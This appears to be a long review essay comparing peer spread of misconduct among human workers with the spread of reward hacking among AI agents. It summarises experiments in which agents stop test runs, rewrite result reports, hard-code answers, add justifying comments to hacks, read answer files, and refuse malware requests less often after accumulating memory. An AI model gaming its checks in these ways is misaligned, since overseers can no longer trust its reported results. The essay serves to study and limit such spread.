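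People who change jobs also get new colleagues, although they usually choose the move. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, used job changes to study private stations that test car emissions in an American city. The stations have a reason to be lenient, since drivers tend to return to stations that pass their cars. The study covered more than three million tests from 2003 and 2004, from which Pierce and Snyder picked out 1,104 inspectors who had worked at two or more stations. These inspectors did about 868,000 of the tests.

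For each inspector, Pierce and Snyder estimated a station's leniency from tests by the other inspectors there, adjusting for the cars' age, model and mileage. They also adjusted for stricter or laxer machines, using readings from nearly new cars, which seldom fail. They then checked whether the same inspector passed more cars at a more lenient station, because a comparison between different inspectors might only show that lenient people had gathered at lenient stations.

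When an inspector moved to a station with a pass rate ten percentage points higher, the inspector's own rate rose by about 1.8 points, or roughly one to two points in other versions of the analysis. Inspectors thus mostly kept their own standards and moved about a fifth of the way towards the new station's. The shift was almost immediate. Most inspectors probably already knew how to get a dirty car through and only had to find out what the new employer would tolerate.

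Pierce and Snyder warn that their method falls short of a randomised experiment, because inspectors chose when and where to move. The stations were also small, and on nearly half of the station days in the sample only one inspector was working, so the influence may have come from the owner's instructions rather than from colleagues. The researchers also inferred fraud from pass rates without observing it. Their suspicion is reasonable, though, because they found in a related paper, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, that when the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

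### Knowing about a rule and seeing someone break it

Neither study can separate learning a technique from learning that colleagues approve of it. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods*, came closer to studying knowledge by itself. The Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment to people on low incomes, rises with earnings up to a maximum and later falls, so a family gets the most if its income is in a particular range. Self-employed people report their own income and can adjust the figure to fall in that range. Chetty and colleagues used the share of people in each postal district who did this to measure residents' knowledge of how the credit varies with income.

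They then looked at wage earners who became eligible for a different amount of credit when a child was born. New parents in high-knowledge districts changed their earnings more sharply to get a larger refund than new parents in low-knowledge districts did. Wages are harder to invent than self-employment income because employers report them too. Looking at changes around a birth also removes fixed differences between people in different districts.

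The study's main weakness as evidence about spread is that it measures how the credit affects earnings, not the rate at which knowledge passes between neighbours. People could have learned from a local tax preparer as easily as from a friend. Adjusting one's hours to get a larger credit is also legal. Still, although the schedule was public everywhere, people in some districts made much more use of it than people in others.

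Researchers can avoid selection in laboratory experiments by deciding at random who sees what. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) gave 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, with 50 cents for each one solved. In one condition an experimenter checked the answers. In the other three, students shredded their worksheets and paid themselves from an envelope, so they could cheat.

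In two of those three conditions, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything and left with the full payment. He wore either a plain T-shirt, to pass as a fellow student, or a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt. Of the 37 students who saw the apparent fellow student cheat, nine also claimed to have solved all 20 puzzles. Only one of the 28 who saw the Pittsburgh student did. Compared with the condition without the actor, average claims were higher when he seemed to be a fellow student and lower when he wore the Pittsburgh shirt. Both groups had seen someone get away with cheating, so Gino and colleagues concluded that social norms mattered more than a change in how students judged the risk of being caught.

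There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The researchers assigned conditions to whole sessions, with only twelve sessions for four conditions, so a few unusual sessions could have affected the result. The missing data is a more serious problem. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #135* (2023), a page on the data behind the paper, both of Gino's co-authors state that they never had the raw data and that none is available for reproducing the results.

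Harvard later revoked Gino's tenure after accusations of data fraud, as Lee, Mao and Paulus reported in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*. Those accusations concerned other papers. Gino maintained her innocence and was suing the university, according to Poets & Quants' *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). Shahar Ayal, a co-author, points to later experiments by other researchers that found a similar difference between in-groups and out-groups. Until someone repeats the original experiment with open data, its figures are best treated as a hypothesis.

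In a second experiment in the same paper, students cheated less after the actor had asked aloud whether cheating was allowed. Gino and colleagues thought the question had drawn attention to honesty, and cited earlier work in which a moral reminder reduced cheating. Verschuere and colleagues repeated that work in many laboratories and found no such effect, which weakens this explanation.

A larger experiment with public data gives better evidence that seeing others cheat matters. Isler and Gächter (2021), in *Conforming with Peers in Honesty and Cooperation*, recruited 815 people online. In each of 40 rounds, participants thought of a digit, saw one drawn by the computer, and could claim 50 cents for a match. Nobody could check what they had thought of. Honest players would claim about four matches on average, but participants claimed 10.8. Halfway through, 329 of them learned how many matches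 a randomly chosen, anonymous stranger had claimed.

Strangers influenced participants towards both honesty and dishonesty, and the influence towards dishonesty tended to be stronger. Participants had not chosen their partners, who gained nothing from persuading them, so the information itself must have mattered. The main weakness is that the game had small stakes and no real victim or risk of punishment, unlike fraud at work. Isler and Gächter also describe an earlier experiment by Heiko Rauhut, which found no clear overall effect of telling people how a group had behaved. Those who had underestimated the group's dishonesty became more dishonest, while those who had overestimated it became more honest.

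### How agents differ from workers

The three explanations for similar behaviour among colleagues, which are selection, a shared environment and influence, also apply to a fleet of agents. Copies of one model share habits, which corresponds to selection. A faulty test that they all face is a shared environment, and a shared store lets them influence each other. An operator can separate the three explanations more cleanly than an economist can, by giving one model the same task many times and choosing at random which runs can read a note.

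Workers often know more than they can easily put into words. Aircraft mechanics showed newcomers on the job how to use the forbidden tap and when to leave it alone. An agent's technique must be written as text or code before it can enter a shared store, and any agent that opens the entry can then read all of it. This should help techniques spread. Chalef and colleagues' transfers between models support this for useful skills, but it is an inference for cheats.

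The tax study is a reason for caution, because publishing a rule did not make it equally well known everywhere. A note in shared memory has no effect if no search returns it. A written note may also leave out limits that people teach in person.

**Speed and fidelity of copying.** Roy needed several conversations to learn the shop's limit on output, whereas an agent can read a short note almost at once. Every reader also gets the same words, unless a language model has rewritten the entry in the meantime. Both differences should make it easier for a practice to spread. Xiong and colleagues' finding on close copying supports this for ordinary records, but applying it to cheats is again an inference.

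People consider who is giving them advice. Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers had more influence on colleagues of a similar age or the same ethnicity, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. An agent that reads a shared store may see only an anonymous procedure and a record of successful uses. If the software presents the entry as the fleet's own experience, the agent has little reason to doubt it. This should make workarounds spread more easily, though that is an inference. Operators can change this by showing where each entry came from or by telling agents to treat entries as unverified.

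**Fear of sanction.** An adviser who commits fraud can lose a job and a licence, but an agent has neither to lose. An operator can stop a run that cheats, but this can deter the next agent only if someone records the penalty where that agent can read it. Without a deterrent, cheating should spread more easily, though this too is an inference. Training can partly replace fear, since a model trained not to cheat may ignore a note on how to cheat even when cheating would go unpunished. Tests of frontier models by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues showed that this protection is incomplete.

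Among the mechanics and the Xerox technicians, reputation was attached to a person. Many agent stores attach it to each entry instead, based on whether the entry passes tests, so an entry that describes a cheat can also rank highly. This ranking method suggests that cheats should spread more easily. Ranking entries by the results of later audits could make them spread less easily.

When employees leave a firm, they take their knowledge with them, so the old firm may lose a trick while the new one gains it. In a fleet of agents, the shared store remains after each run ends, so a new agent can find an old technique on its first task. Turnover should therefore do less to stop techniques from spreading within a fleet. Spread between fleets should be harder, unless their operators exchange skills or take them from the same public library. Both points are inferences, although Chalef and colleagues'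 transfers suggest that replacing the model would not make the stored techniques useless.

A workforce usually includes some people who will refuse a bad practice and perhaps a few who will report it. Copies of one model are likely to react in similar ways to a note describing a way around a rule, apart from some random variation between runs. The workaround may therefore spread to most of the fleet if the model tends to accept it, or not spread at all if the model tends to reject it. This too is an inference, and a fleet that mixes different models should behave more like a human workforce.

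Dimmock and colleagues counted fraud over the three years after a merger. A fleet of agents can complete and record many tasks in a day, so a technique could reach many agents before a person checks the shared memory. That should make it easier for techniques to spread, but how far they spread before a person notices depends on the monitoring, so this is also an inference. Speed alone does not increase the number of agents a technique eventually reaches. If each case leads to fewer than one other on average, as the advisers' figures suggest, faster copying only makes the chain end sooner.

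### Whether the comparison depends on human motives

One objection to the comparison is that it attributes human motives to models. Advisers want commissions, inspectors want to keep their employers happy, and students may want to fit in with their classmates. An agent doesn't need an income, and there is no need to assume it wants to belong to a group. If misconduct spreads among people because of these motives, studies of people may be a poor guide to agents.

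The objection holds for the 37% figure from financial advisers, which nobody should expect to reappear in a fleet of coding agents, and for any explanation that depends on shame or loyalty. But Dimmock and colleagues distinguish two ways colleagues can influence each other. An adviser may conform because they care what the others do, or may learn from them that misconduct pays and how to commit it. Copying what visibly succeeds requires only the second kind of influence, and an agent can do it without wanting anything a person would want.

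Cheats can come to dominate a shared store even if no agent prefers them to honest methods. Suppose a store starts with ten honest methods and ten cheats, and adds a new copy of a method each time it passes. In each round, one agent follows each entry, whatever it contains. Honest methods pass half the time and cheats always pass, so the number of honest entries grows by half each round while the number of cheats doubles. After five rounds, cheats make up about 81% of the store.

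Unlike the agents in the example, real agents do not follow every entry they find. They can recognise a cheat and refuse to use it, and developers train them to do so. This resistance could be strong enough to stop the process. Measuring how often agents follow a note they could recognise as a cheat requires experiments on agents, because studies of brokers or car inspectors cannot measure it.

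## Experiments in which one agent's cheating reaches others

Hu and colleagues, from Meta and Duke University, trained small models to cheat on programming tasks, showed the results to ordinary models, and counted how often the ordinary models then cheated in the same way. Nobody told the ordinary models to cheat or to copy what they saw, but several did, some in most of their submissions. These included models from Anthropic and Google that are much more capable than the small models they copied.

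### What counts as a confirmed hack

Each agent had to write a Python function that solved a programming competition problem, and it could submit extra files with its solution. A lenient evaluator ran everything through a standard testing program, which executes the code and loads the submitted files, so a submission could interfere with its own marking. Hu and colleagues looked for three known ways of doing this: stopping the test run before it records a failure, making any answer count as correct, and changing the report of the results.

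A strict evaluator closed all three gaps. It called the function directly on the same test inputs, in a separate process, and compared the answers as text. The researchers used it only for auditing, so agents got no reward for passing it.

A submission counted as a confirmed hack only if a scanner found one of the three mechanisms in its code, the lenient evaluator passed it, and the strict evaluator failed it. All three conditions are needed because code can contain a mechanism that doesn't affect the result, and an honest solution can fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. The researchers read 400 of the submissions that met these conditions, and all were hacks.

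That check shows that the test rarely flags an honest submission as a cheat, but it doesn't show how many cheats the test misses. By design, the test misses programs that store the expected answers to the tests, a familiar kind of cheat. These programs pass the strict evaluator too, because the inputs are the same. They accounted for most of the trained Qwen models' strict passes but aren't counted in the rates of confirmed hacks, so those rates are a minimum.

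### How the source agents learned to cheat

The team began with four open-weight base models: Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the first main stage of training, each model read about 47,000 synthetic documents on the testing environment and its weaknesses, which stood in for what a model might pick up from public documentation. The documents described the exploits as misaligned behaviour rather than as tips. Each model then had some ordinary instruction training, with references to reward hacking filtered out. The second main stage was 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard tasks. The team kept another 163 tasks for the experiments.

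In that second stage, an answer could earn up to five points: four for passing the lenient evaluator and one for a tidy format. The instructions did not mention cheating, but all four models eventually cheated, and they often left the hack out of their written reasoning. In a separate version, the instructions listed the three mechanisms. Forbidding the models to use them delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

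Two of the trained models became the sources for the later experiments. The larger Qwen model mostly changed the report of the results, while Gemma mostly stopped the test run.

### Copying from a teammate's passed work

The receiving agents ran on fourteen models that had not been through this training. Their instructions described them as software engineers on a team with a shared library of solutions. Each agent saw three, five or ten of a source's passing submissions, under a heading stating that all had passed the automated grader, and then had to solve a new task. The submissions came from other tasks, so the agent could reuse a way of passing but not an answer.

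The instructions neither recommended nor prohibited cheating. They mentioned the feature of the test set-up that the Qwen source's hack relies on, but did not call it a weakness. This mention may have made the hack easier to understand.

The propagation rate is the share of the receiving agents' submissions that are confirmed hacks. For Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 51.5% with three examples from the Qwen source to 73.6% with five and 84.9% with ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash started higher, at 69.1% and 65.8%, and reached about 77%. Claude Opus 5 stayed between 15% and 18%, and GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Most of the open models were also close to zero, although Qwen3-235B rose from 9.2% to 40.9%.

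The Gemma source had less influence. Claude Opus 4.7 copied Gemma's hack in 15% to 19% of submissions, and extra examples made little difference. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker influence to how the code looks. The Qwen source's hack resembles ordinary testing equipment that a programmer might reuse, whereas Gemma's usually replaced the solution and had no visible connection with the task.

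A low rate can mean that a model refused to cheat, or that it failed to understand or reproduce the trick. The second explanation is plausible for the small open models but a poor one for GPT-5.5, which is a strong programmer.

To find out which part of the training mattered, the team repeated the test with sources that had gone through only one of the two stages. These sources seldom passed even the lenient evaluator, so the researchers let them make more attempts until there were enough passing examples to show. None of the fourteen receiving models produced a confirmed hack when the source had only had reinforcement learning, and the highest rate was 2.1% when it had only read the documents. Seeing a teammate's passing code evidently does not make these models cheat unless that code contains a cheat.

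However, the hack can also spread from a model that did not learn to cheat in training. In another control, the researchers told an ordinary Gemma model to use the hack and encourage others to adopt it. Its passing submissions contained hacks about as often as the trained Gemma's did, and the receiving agents adopted them at similar rates. An ordinary Qwen model with the same kind of instructions rarely produced a working hack, so the receiving agents had little to copy. At least for the Gemma hack, the receiving agents seem to have responded to the code itself, regardless of whether its author had learned to cheat in training or been told to.

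### What changes after a failed attempt

These rates cover only an agent's first attempt at each task. Agents in real use can usually see why they failed and try again, so Hu and colleagues added retries. An agent that failed the lenient evaluator received the error output and could revise its code for up to eight rounds, with the source's examples still in the conversation.

GPT-5.5 looks much less resistant in this test. With the Qwen source, it produced a confirmed hack in 14.5% of cases after three examples and in 24.9% after ten. Unlike the earlier percentages, these cover only tasks that GPT-5.5 failed at the first attempt, and they count a task if it was hacked in any later round. The results varied considerably between repetitions, but a test that stopped after the first attempt would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

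The change of base also explains why Claude Opus 4.7's rate after ten examples was oddly low in this test, at only 17.9%. A hack that passes ends the attempt, so the count left out tasks on which the model cheated straight away. The rate was low for that reason, and not because feedback had made the model more honest.

Some models might have cheated out of frustration, even without the examples. The test had no group that received feedback after seeing only honest examples, but a related experiment makes this explanation unlikely for most of the models. Agents in that experiment worked from an honest agent's plans, received the same kind of feedback and had up to 16 attempts, yet they produced a confirmed hack on at most 1% of tasks. The examples' role is less certain for GPT-5.5, which was not in that experiment because filters on its API prevented the researchers from testing it at scale.

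### Chains that outlast the source

The team tested whether a cheat keeps spreading without the agent that started it, which would make it harder to contain. They built chains of six receiving agents, all running the same ordinary model. The first agent used the source's passing submissions as examples, the second used the first agent's, and so on to the sixth. The source took part only at the beginning, and nobody removed hacks along the way.

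On the full set of tasks, honest solutions mostly diluted the hacks. The researchers then built chains from harder tasks, those each model had solved in at most four of eight attempts, and the hacks often survived. In chains that began with the Qwen source, hacks remained common for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 and declined without disappearing for several other models. In Gemini 3.1 Pro chains that began with the Gemma source, hacks became more common, rising sharply between the second and third agents.

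As the code passed along the chain, later agents placed the command that stopped the tests inside a program that otherwise looked normal, and added comments explaining why it was there. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how persuasive these comments were on a scale from 0 to 5. Both the share of hacks with a justification and the average rating rose along the chain. This can happen without any agent trying to convince the next one. If agents are more willing to copy a hack that comes with a plausible comment, they will copy the comment too, and versions without one will disappear. The team's estimates fit this explanation, since they predict that hacks will grow from a small share only when the hacked code includes a justification.

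The last agent in one of these chains then became a source itself, and it was far more influential than the Gemma model that had started the chain. With ten examples from this agent, Qwen3-235B's rate was 87.1%, compared with 15.6% when the examples came from the Gemma model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate rose from 19.1% to 59.8%. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly copied anything before, reached 7.7%. An operator who tested a fleet's agents against the first version of a hack could therefore underestimate how they would respond to a later one.

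### The shared-memory test

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose which submissions an agent saw. The shared-memory test is closer to a working team. In each of a run's 12 rounds, a source agent and a receiving agent solved the same new task without seeing each other's answers. The software then added both submissions and the lenient evaluator's verdicts to a shared memory. The team did 30 runs for each pairing and ran the whole set three times, for up to 1,080 submissions by each receiving model for each source.

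The receiving agent's instructions described the memory as a record of everyone's past work and the grader's results. Under these instructions, the agent could consult the record and was responsible for its own task. The memory's contents appeared in the prompt above each new problem, so the agent did not have to search for them.

The table compares these results with direct copying from the Qwen source. All figures are percentages of submissions. In the last column, the source is the agent from the end of the Gemini chain.

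| Receiving model | Direct copying, ten examples | Memory, Qwen source | Memory, Gemma source | Memory, end-of-chain source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 28.7 | 13.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
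| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The other five models stayed below 1% with every source.

Hacks did spread through the memory, but in most cases less than through hand-picked examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 76.7% with hand-picked examples to 4.3% with the memory. This may be partly because the memory was empty in the first round and held little in the next few. It also kept failed submissions and the receiving agent's own honest work, so hacks made up a smaller part of what the agent read. Hu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

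The test had no comparison group with an honest source, so it does not directly measure amplification, the extra gaming that a shared memory causes. The other controls make up for much of this. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no confirmed hacks after seeing examples from a source with only one stage of training, except in one version, where the rate was 1%. So it is very unlikely to have reached 28.7% by inventing the same hacks itself.

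Two agents taking turns are also only a small model of a fleet. The memory had no search, ranking or deletion, and it stored complete submissions, whereas many commercial systems store summaries. The difference in what is stored may matter, because *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that the notes an agent wrote for itself often changed its later behaviour more than the full record of the same work did.

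### Plans, task assignments and combined answers

A cheat can also pass between agents that do different jobs. Hu and colleagues asked the two sources, which had trained only as programmers, to write plans in plain language for a programmer agent to carry out. The Qwen source told the programmer to cheat in about 72% of its plans, nearly always openly. The Gemma source did so in about 31% of its plans, and in almost a third of those it disguised the cheat as a normal step.

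With the Qwen planner, every receiving model cheated on at least some tasks. Llama-3.3-70B had copied almost nothing from teammates' code, but it cheated on 16.0% of tasks when it had one attempt at following a plan, and on 40.9% when it could retry and the planner could revise its advice. Claude Opus 4.7, which had copied code most often, cheated on 6.4% and 10.4% of tasks in the same two conditions. A model that resists one route may be open to another, perhaps because a plan contains explicit instructions, while an agent reading code has to work out why it passed. The programmers were also directly instructed to implement the plan, which puts more pressure on an agent than a note it is free to ignore.

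Cheating can also affect which agent gets the work. In another experiment, one agent assigned each task to one of four programmers. It could see their earlier submissions, how often they had passed the lenient evaluator, and what they cost. Several assigning models chose the cheating programmer more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model in the same position. Some still did so when the researchers removed the information on cost and size. The assigning agents did not themselves cheat, but in a fleet with a shared memory, giving a cheating agent more tasks would also mean storing more of its code.

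Finally, four agents solved each task separately, and a fifth wrote the team's final answer after seeing all four submissions and their results under the lenient evaluator. When an honest teammate had passed along with the source, fewer than 1% of the final answers were confirmed hacks. When only the source had passed, the rate rose to 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with the Gemma source and 34.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Qwen source. Most of the other models stayed near zero, so an agent that combines answers can avoid passing on a cheat even when no honest submission has passed.

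### How far the results reach

The most obvious objection is that the researchers built the cheats in. They trained the source agents until hacking was common, and in most tests the receiving agents saw several hacks at once, whereas an operator's fleet might begin with one odd entry among thousands of honest ones. The control with an ordinary Gemma model answers part of the objection, since it showed that a hack could spread even when the agent that wrote it had no special training. It does not show how often such an agent would come up with a hack.

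The evaluator also made it unusually easy for hacks to spread. It had the same known weaknesses on all 163 tasks, so an agent could reuse a hack unchanged on any of them. Many real flaws are narrower. If a test for postcodes wrongly accepts an empty answer, that doesn't help an agent working on invoices, so a note about the flaw would have fewer chances to spread. But companies do reuse testing software across whole projects, and a flaw in that software would resemble those in the experiment.

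Short programming puzzles don't reproduce the conditions of a real code base, where other people's code depends on the result and a hack may break something within days. They also leave out routine review. The team found that asking the programming agent to check its own work, or having a second agent check it, reduced the number of hacks. The experiments show that ordinary models will copy a working cheat from another agent's output, at rates that differ enormously between models, but they cannot be used to estimate the rate in any particular fleet.

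### Spread without a trained source

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), from Harvard Business School, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all running released models, with no specially trained agent as the source. Each agent had a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The study therefore counts a form of cheating that Hu and colleagues leave out.

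In one experiment, teams of four or sixteen agents shared a file that listed each member's submission from the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. The file was empty in the first round, yet 33% of the agents cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The first cheats therefore arose without any influence from the shared file.

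In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That gap overstates the influence of the file, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates as well. A further experiment avoided this because the number of accepted cheats in the file was set in advance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheats and 96% when it contained one. The rate rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

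Marking a cheat as unacceptable reduced copying but did not stop it. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations, and the evidence supports both. Agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, so changing the label changes how many of them cheat. The code also shows agents how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating, and they can still learn this from code labelled "rejected".

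Agents were also more likely to copy cheats written by other agents (48 of 84 cases) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84). Studies that rely on planted content could therefore understate how readily agents copy each other.

The results on lasting memory are less alarming. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a different problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the file for that problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file the first time. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group. One likely reason is that each cheat fitted a particular faulty test, so the notes could pass on an attitude to such tests but no code that would work on the next one. By contrast, the stored hack in Hu and colleagues'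 experiments worked on every task.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where the planted honest agents kept quiet, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

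Warnings from honest agents worked best if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. When an honest agent left a note in the file explaining why it had abandoned the task, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. This suggests that warnings in a shared memory may not cancel out the techniques stored beside them.

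These experiments are biased by design towards spread. No honest program could pass, so the file could never contain an accepted honest solution, and such solutions diluted the hacks in Hu and colleagues' chains. Most of the agents also ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The two studies disagree about which companies' models are more resistant, but they tested different versions under different rules, so neither provides a reliable ranking.

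### When agents only hear about a cheat

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested a weaker form of contact. They put three agents in a team chat with a scripted fourth and gave each of the three a different programming task with one faulty test. In some teams, the scripted agent said that it had cheated on its own faulty test and that everyone did so. In others, it said that it had left the test failing and explained why, or it said nothing. The experiment covered 420 teams and seven models.

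The admission raised the overall cheating rate only slightly, from 62.9% with a silent teammate to 66.2%. An honest teammate lowered it to 55.7%. The effects varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 78.3% to 98.3% after the admission and fell to 45.0% after the honest message. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the chat, and most of its agents had written code to satisfy the faulty test before the scripted agent posted anything.

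The set-up may explain why the effect was so much smaller than in Vaid's experiments. Every agent learned at the start that its work would be accepted if all the tests passed, and that it had already failed three times. The instructions prohibited changing the test file but not writing special code for a test input. Agents in every group cheated so often that the rate could not rise much further. The scripted message also described a cheat in a sentence, whereas an entry in Vaid's file showed working code.

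The message did change how agents explained themselves. Among those that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal or common practice after reading the admission, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. Some described it as the team's norm, based on a single teammate's remark. This resembles the justifications that built up in Hu and colleagues' chains, though here the agents took the excuse from a message rather than from code comments.

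Ozer and colleagues found no clear sign that cheating spread among the unscripted agents, mainly because only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything. In the shared-memory experiments, software recorded every submission automatically, so agents could not keep a technique private. When agents choose what to post, what they share may depend heavily on the model. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the message-board incident at OpenAI, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents 2% of the time, while GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often then shared its exploit.

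## Experiments on what saved experience does to an agent

An agent can pick up bad habits from its own records, without other agents. To test this, researchers let an agent do ordinary work and save what it learned, then give it a task on which those lessons may mislead it. These tests can show how a group of agents might gradually develop bad habits without an attacker. In other experiments, researchers write the harmful text themselves, put it into one agent and track where it spreads. This can only show which routes such text could take once it exists.

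### A memory of ordinary work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from past attempts and reuses them. They ran it on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it practise on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds. They then gave it 160 requests to write malware, once with no memory and once with the saved strategies in its prompt.

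With the memory, the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack. The model's weights stayed the same, so the extra text in the prompt must have caused the change. Besides listing the strategies, that text encouraged the agent to use them to complete the current task, and that encouragement alone might have made it less willing to refuse.

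Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for the same effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents built up records from harmless tasks only, either on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. When the memory stayed fixed during testing, every model carried out a larger share of harmful requests on all three safety tests, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On harmful browser tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the memory kept growing during use, the share rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level.

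A longer prompt alone can make a model behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues also removed the records and padded the instructions to the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 51% with records from a growing memory. The other four models in this comparison also stayed close to their original rates on these tasks when given the padded instructions. Retrieving more records at a time made GPT-4o less safe, although each record was harmless.

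The researchers then read the cases in which the records had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Many records gave general steps for a task, such as opening something and putting an object inside. Others described steps that are harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. In some cases, the records had only helped the agent format its commands correctly. Such formatting help accounted for 38.9% of the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's household tests, so some of its earlier responses had been safe only because it had failed to complete the task.

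Zhao and colleagues also tried a memory that included harmful tasks the agent had refused. Including these refusals reduced the damage, but the agent also began to refuse harmless requests. A memory that keeps only completed work has no examples of an agent rightly stopping, which is what the agents in Vaid's experiments should have done.

Saved experience can also make an agent worse at its job, as it did in Shang and colleagues' command-line tasks. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent can perform worse than one with no memory if it accumulates experience without consolidating it.

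### Ratings that reward the wrong action

Shao and colleagues also tested a second memory system, AgentNet, which shows an agent its past actions and how well each one scored. This experiment was closer to a test of specification gaming, where an agent games a check, than experiments on whether agents carry out harmful requests. The agents handled cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, for example, the prompt defined a successful conversation as one that ended with a satisfaction score of at least 90.

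For 40 of these cases, the researchers wrote the history themselves, with three successes and three failures in each. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had scored well before but went against the interests of the user or the company. None did this without the memory. When a user in one medical case had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The experiment shows how models respond to a skewed history, but not how they would come to have one. The definition of success in the prompt may also have pushed them towards the best-scoring action.

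In a longer test, the agent built its own history. For 100 rounds, language models played the customer, the service agent and the person rating the reply. Every ten rounds, the researchers checked the agent on ten test requests. Its behaviour held steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then came to favour refunds whatever the customer had asked.

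Each check used only ten requests, so the exact timing may not mean much. But the sequence matches the postcode example, and nobody had planted the refund. *ANCHOR* (2026) proposes an outside supervisor for agents that learn from experience. It calls the same failure memory-induced reward hacking and measures it in four similar scenarios.

A short instruction to treat memories as reference material and decide independently helped in both of Shao and colleagues' set-ups. The average rate of bad choices in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Neither rate returned to its level when the agents had no memory.

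### Cheating once and cheating again

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave agents a dishonest way to win at games and recorded whether they used it. In the memory experiment, an agent played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a puzzle in which the player has a few guesses to find a hidden word. The agent remembered all its earlier games. The answer was in a file that the agent could find by searching the folders, and the software logged a hack whenever the agent read that file.

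Three models played 20 such series each. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found and used the file. Once an agent had read the file, it almost always read it again in later games. Two other models never cheated in this setting.

Memory is a simple explanation for the repeated cheating, since an agent that remembers where the answer is no longer has to look for it. However, the experiment did not include agents that found the file and then lost their memory of it, so some of the repeated cheating may have come from agents that were more inclined to cheat from the start. Roth and colleagues' agents also kept the entire conversation, whereas Vaid found no clear carry-over when a fresh agent had only the notes.

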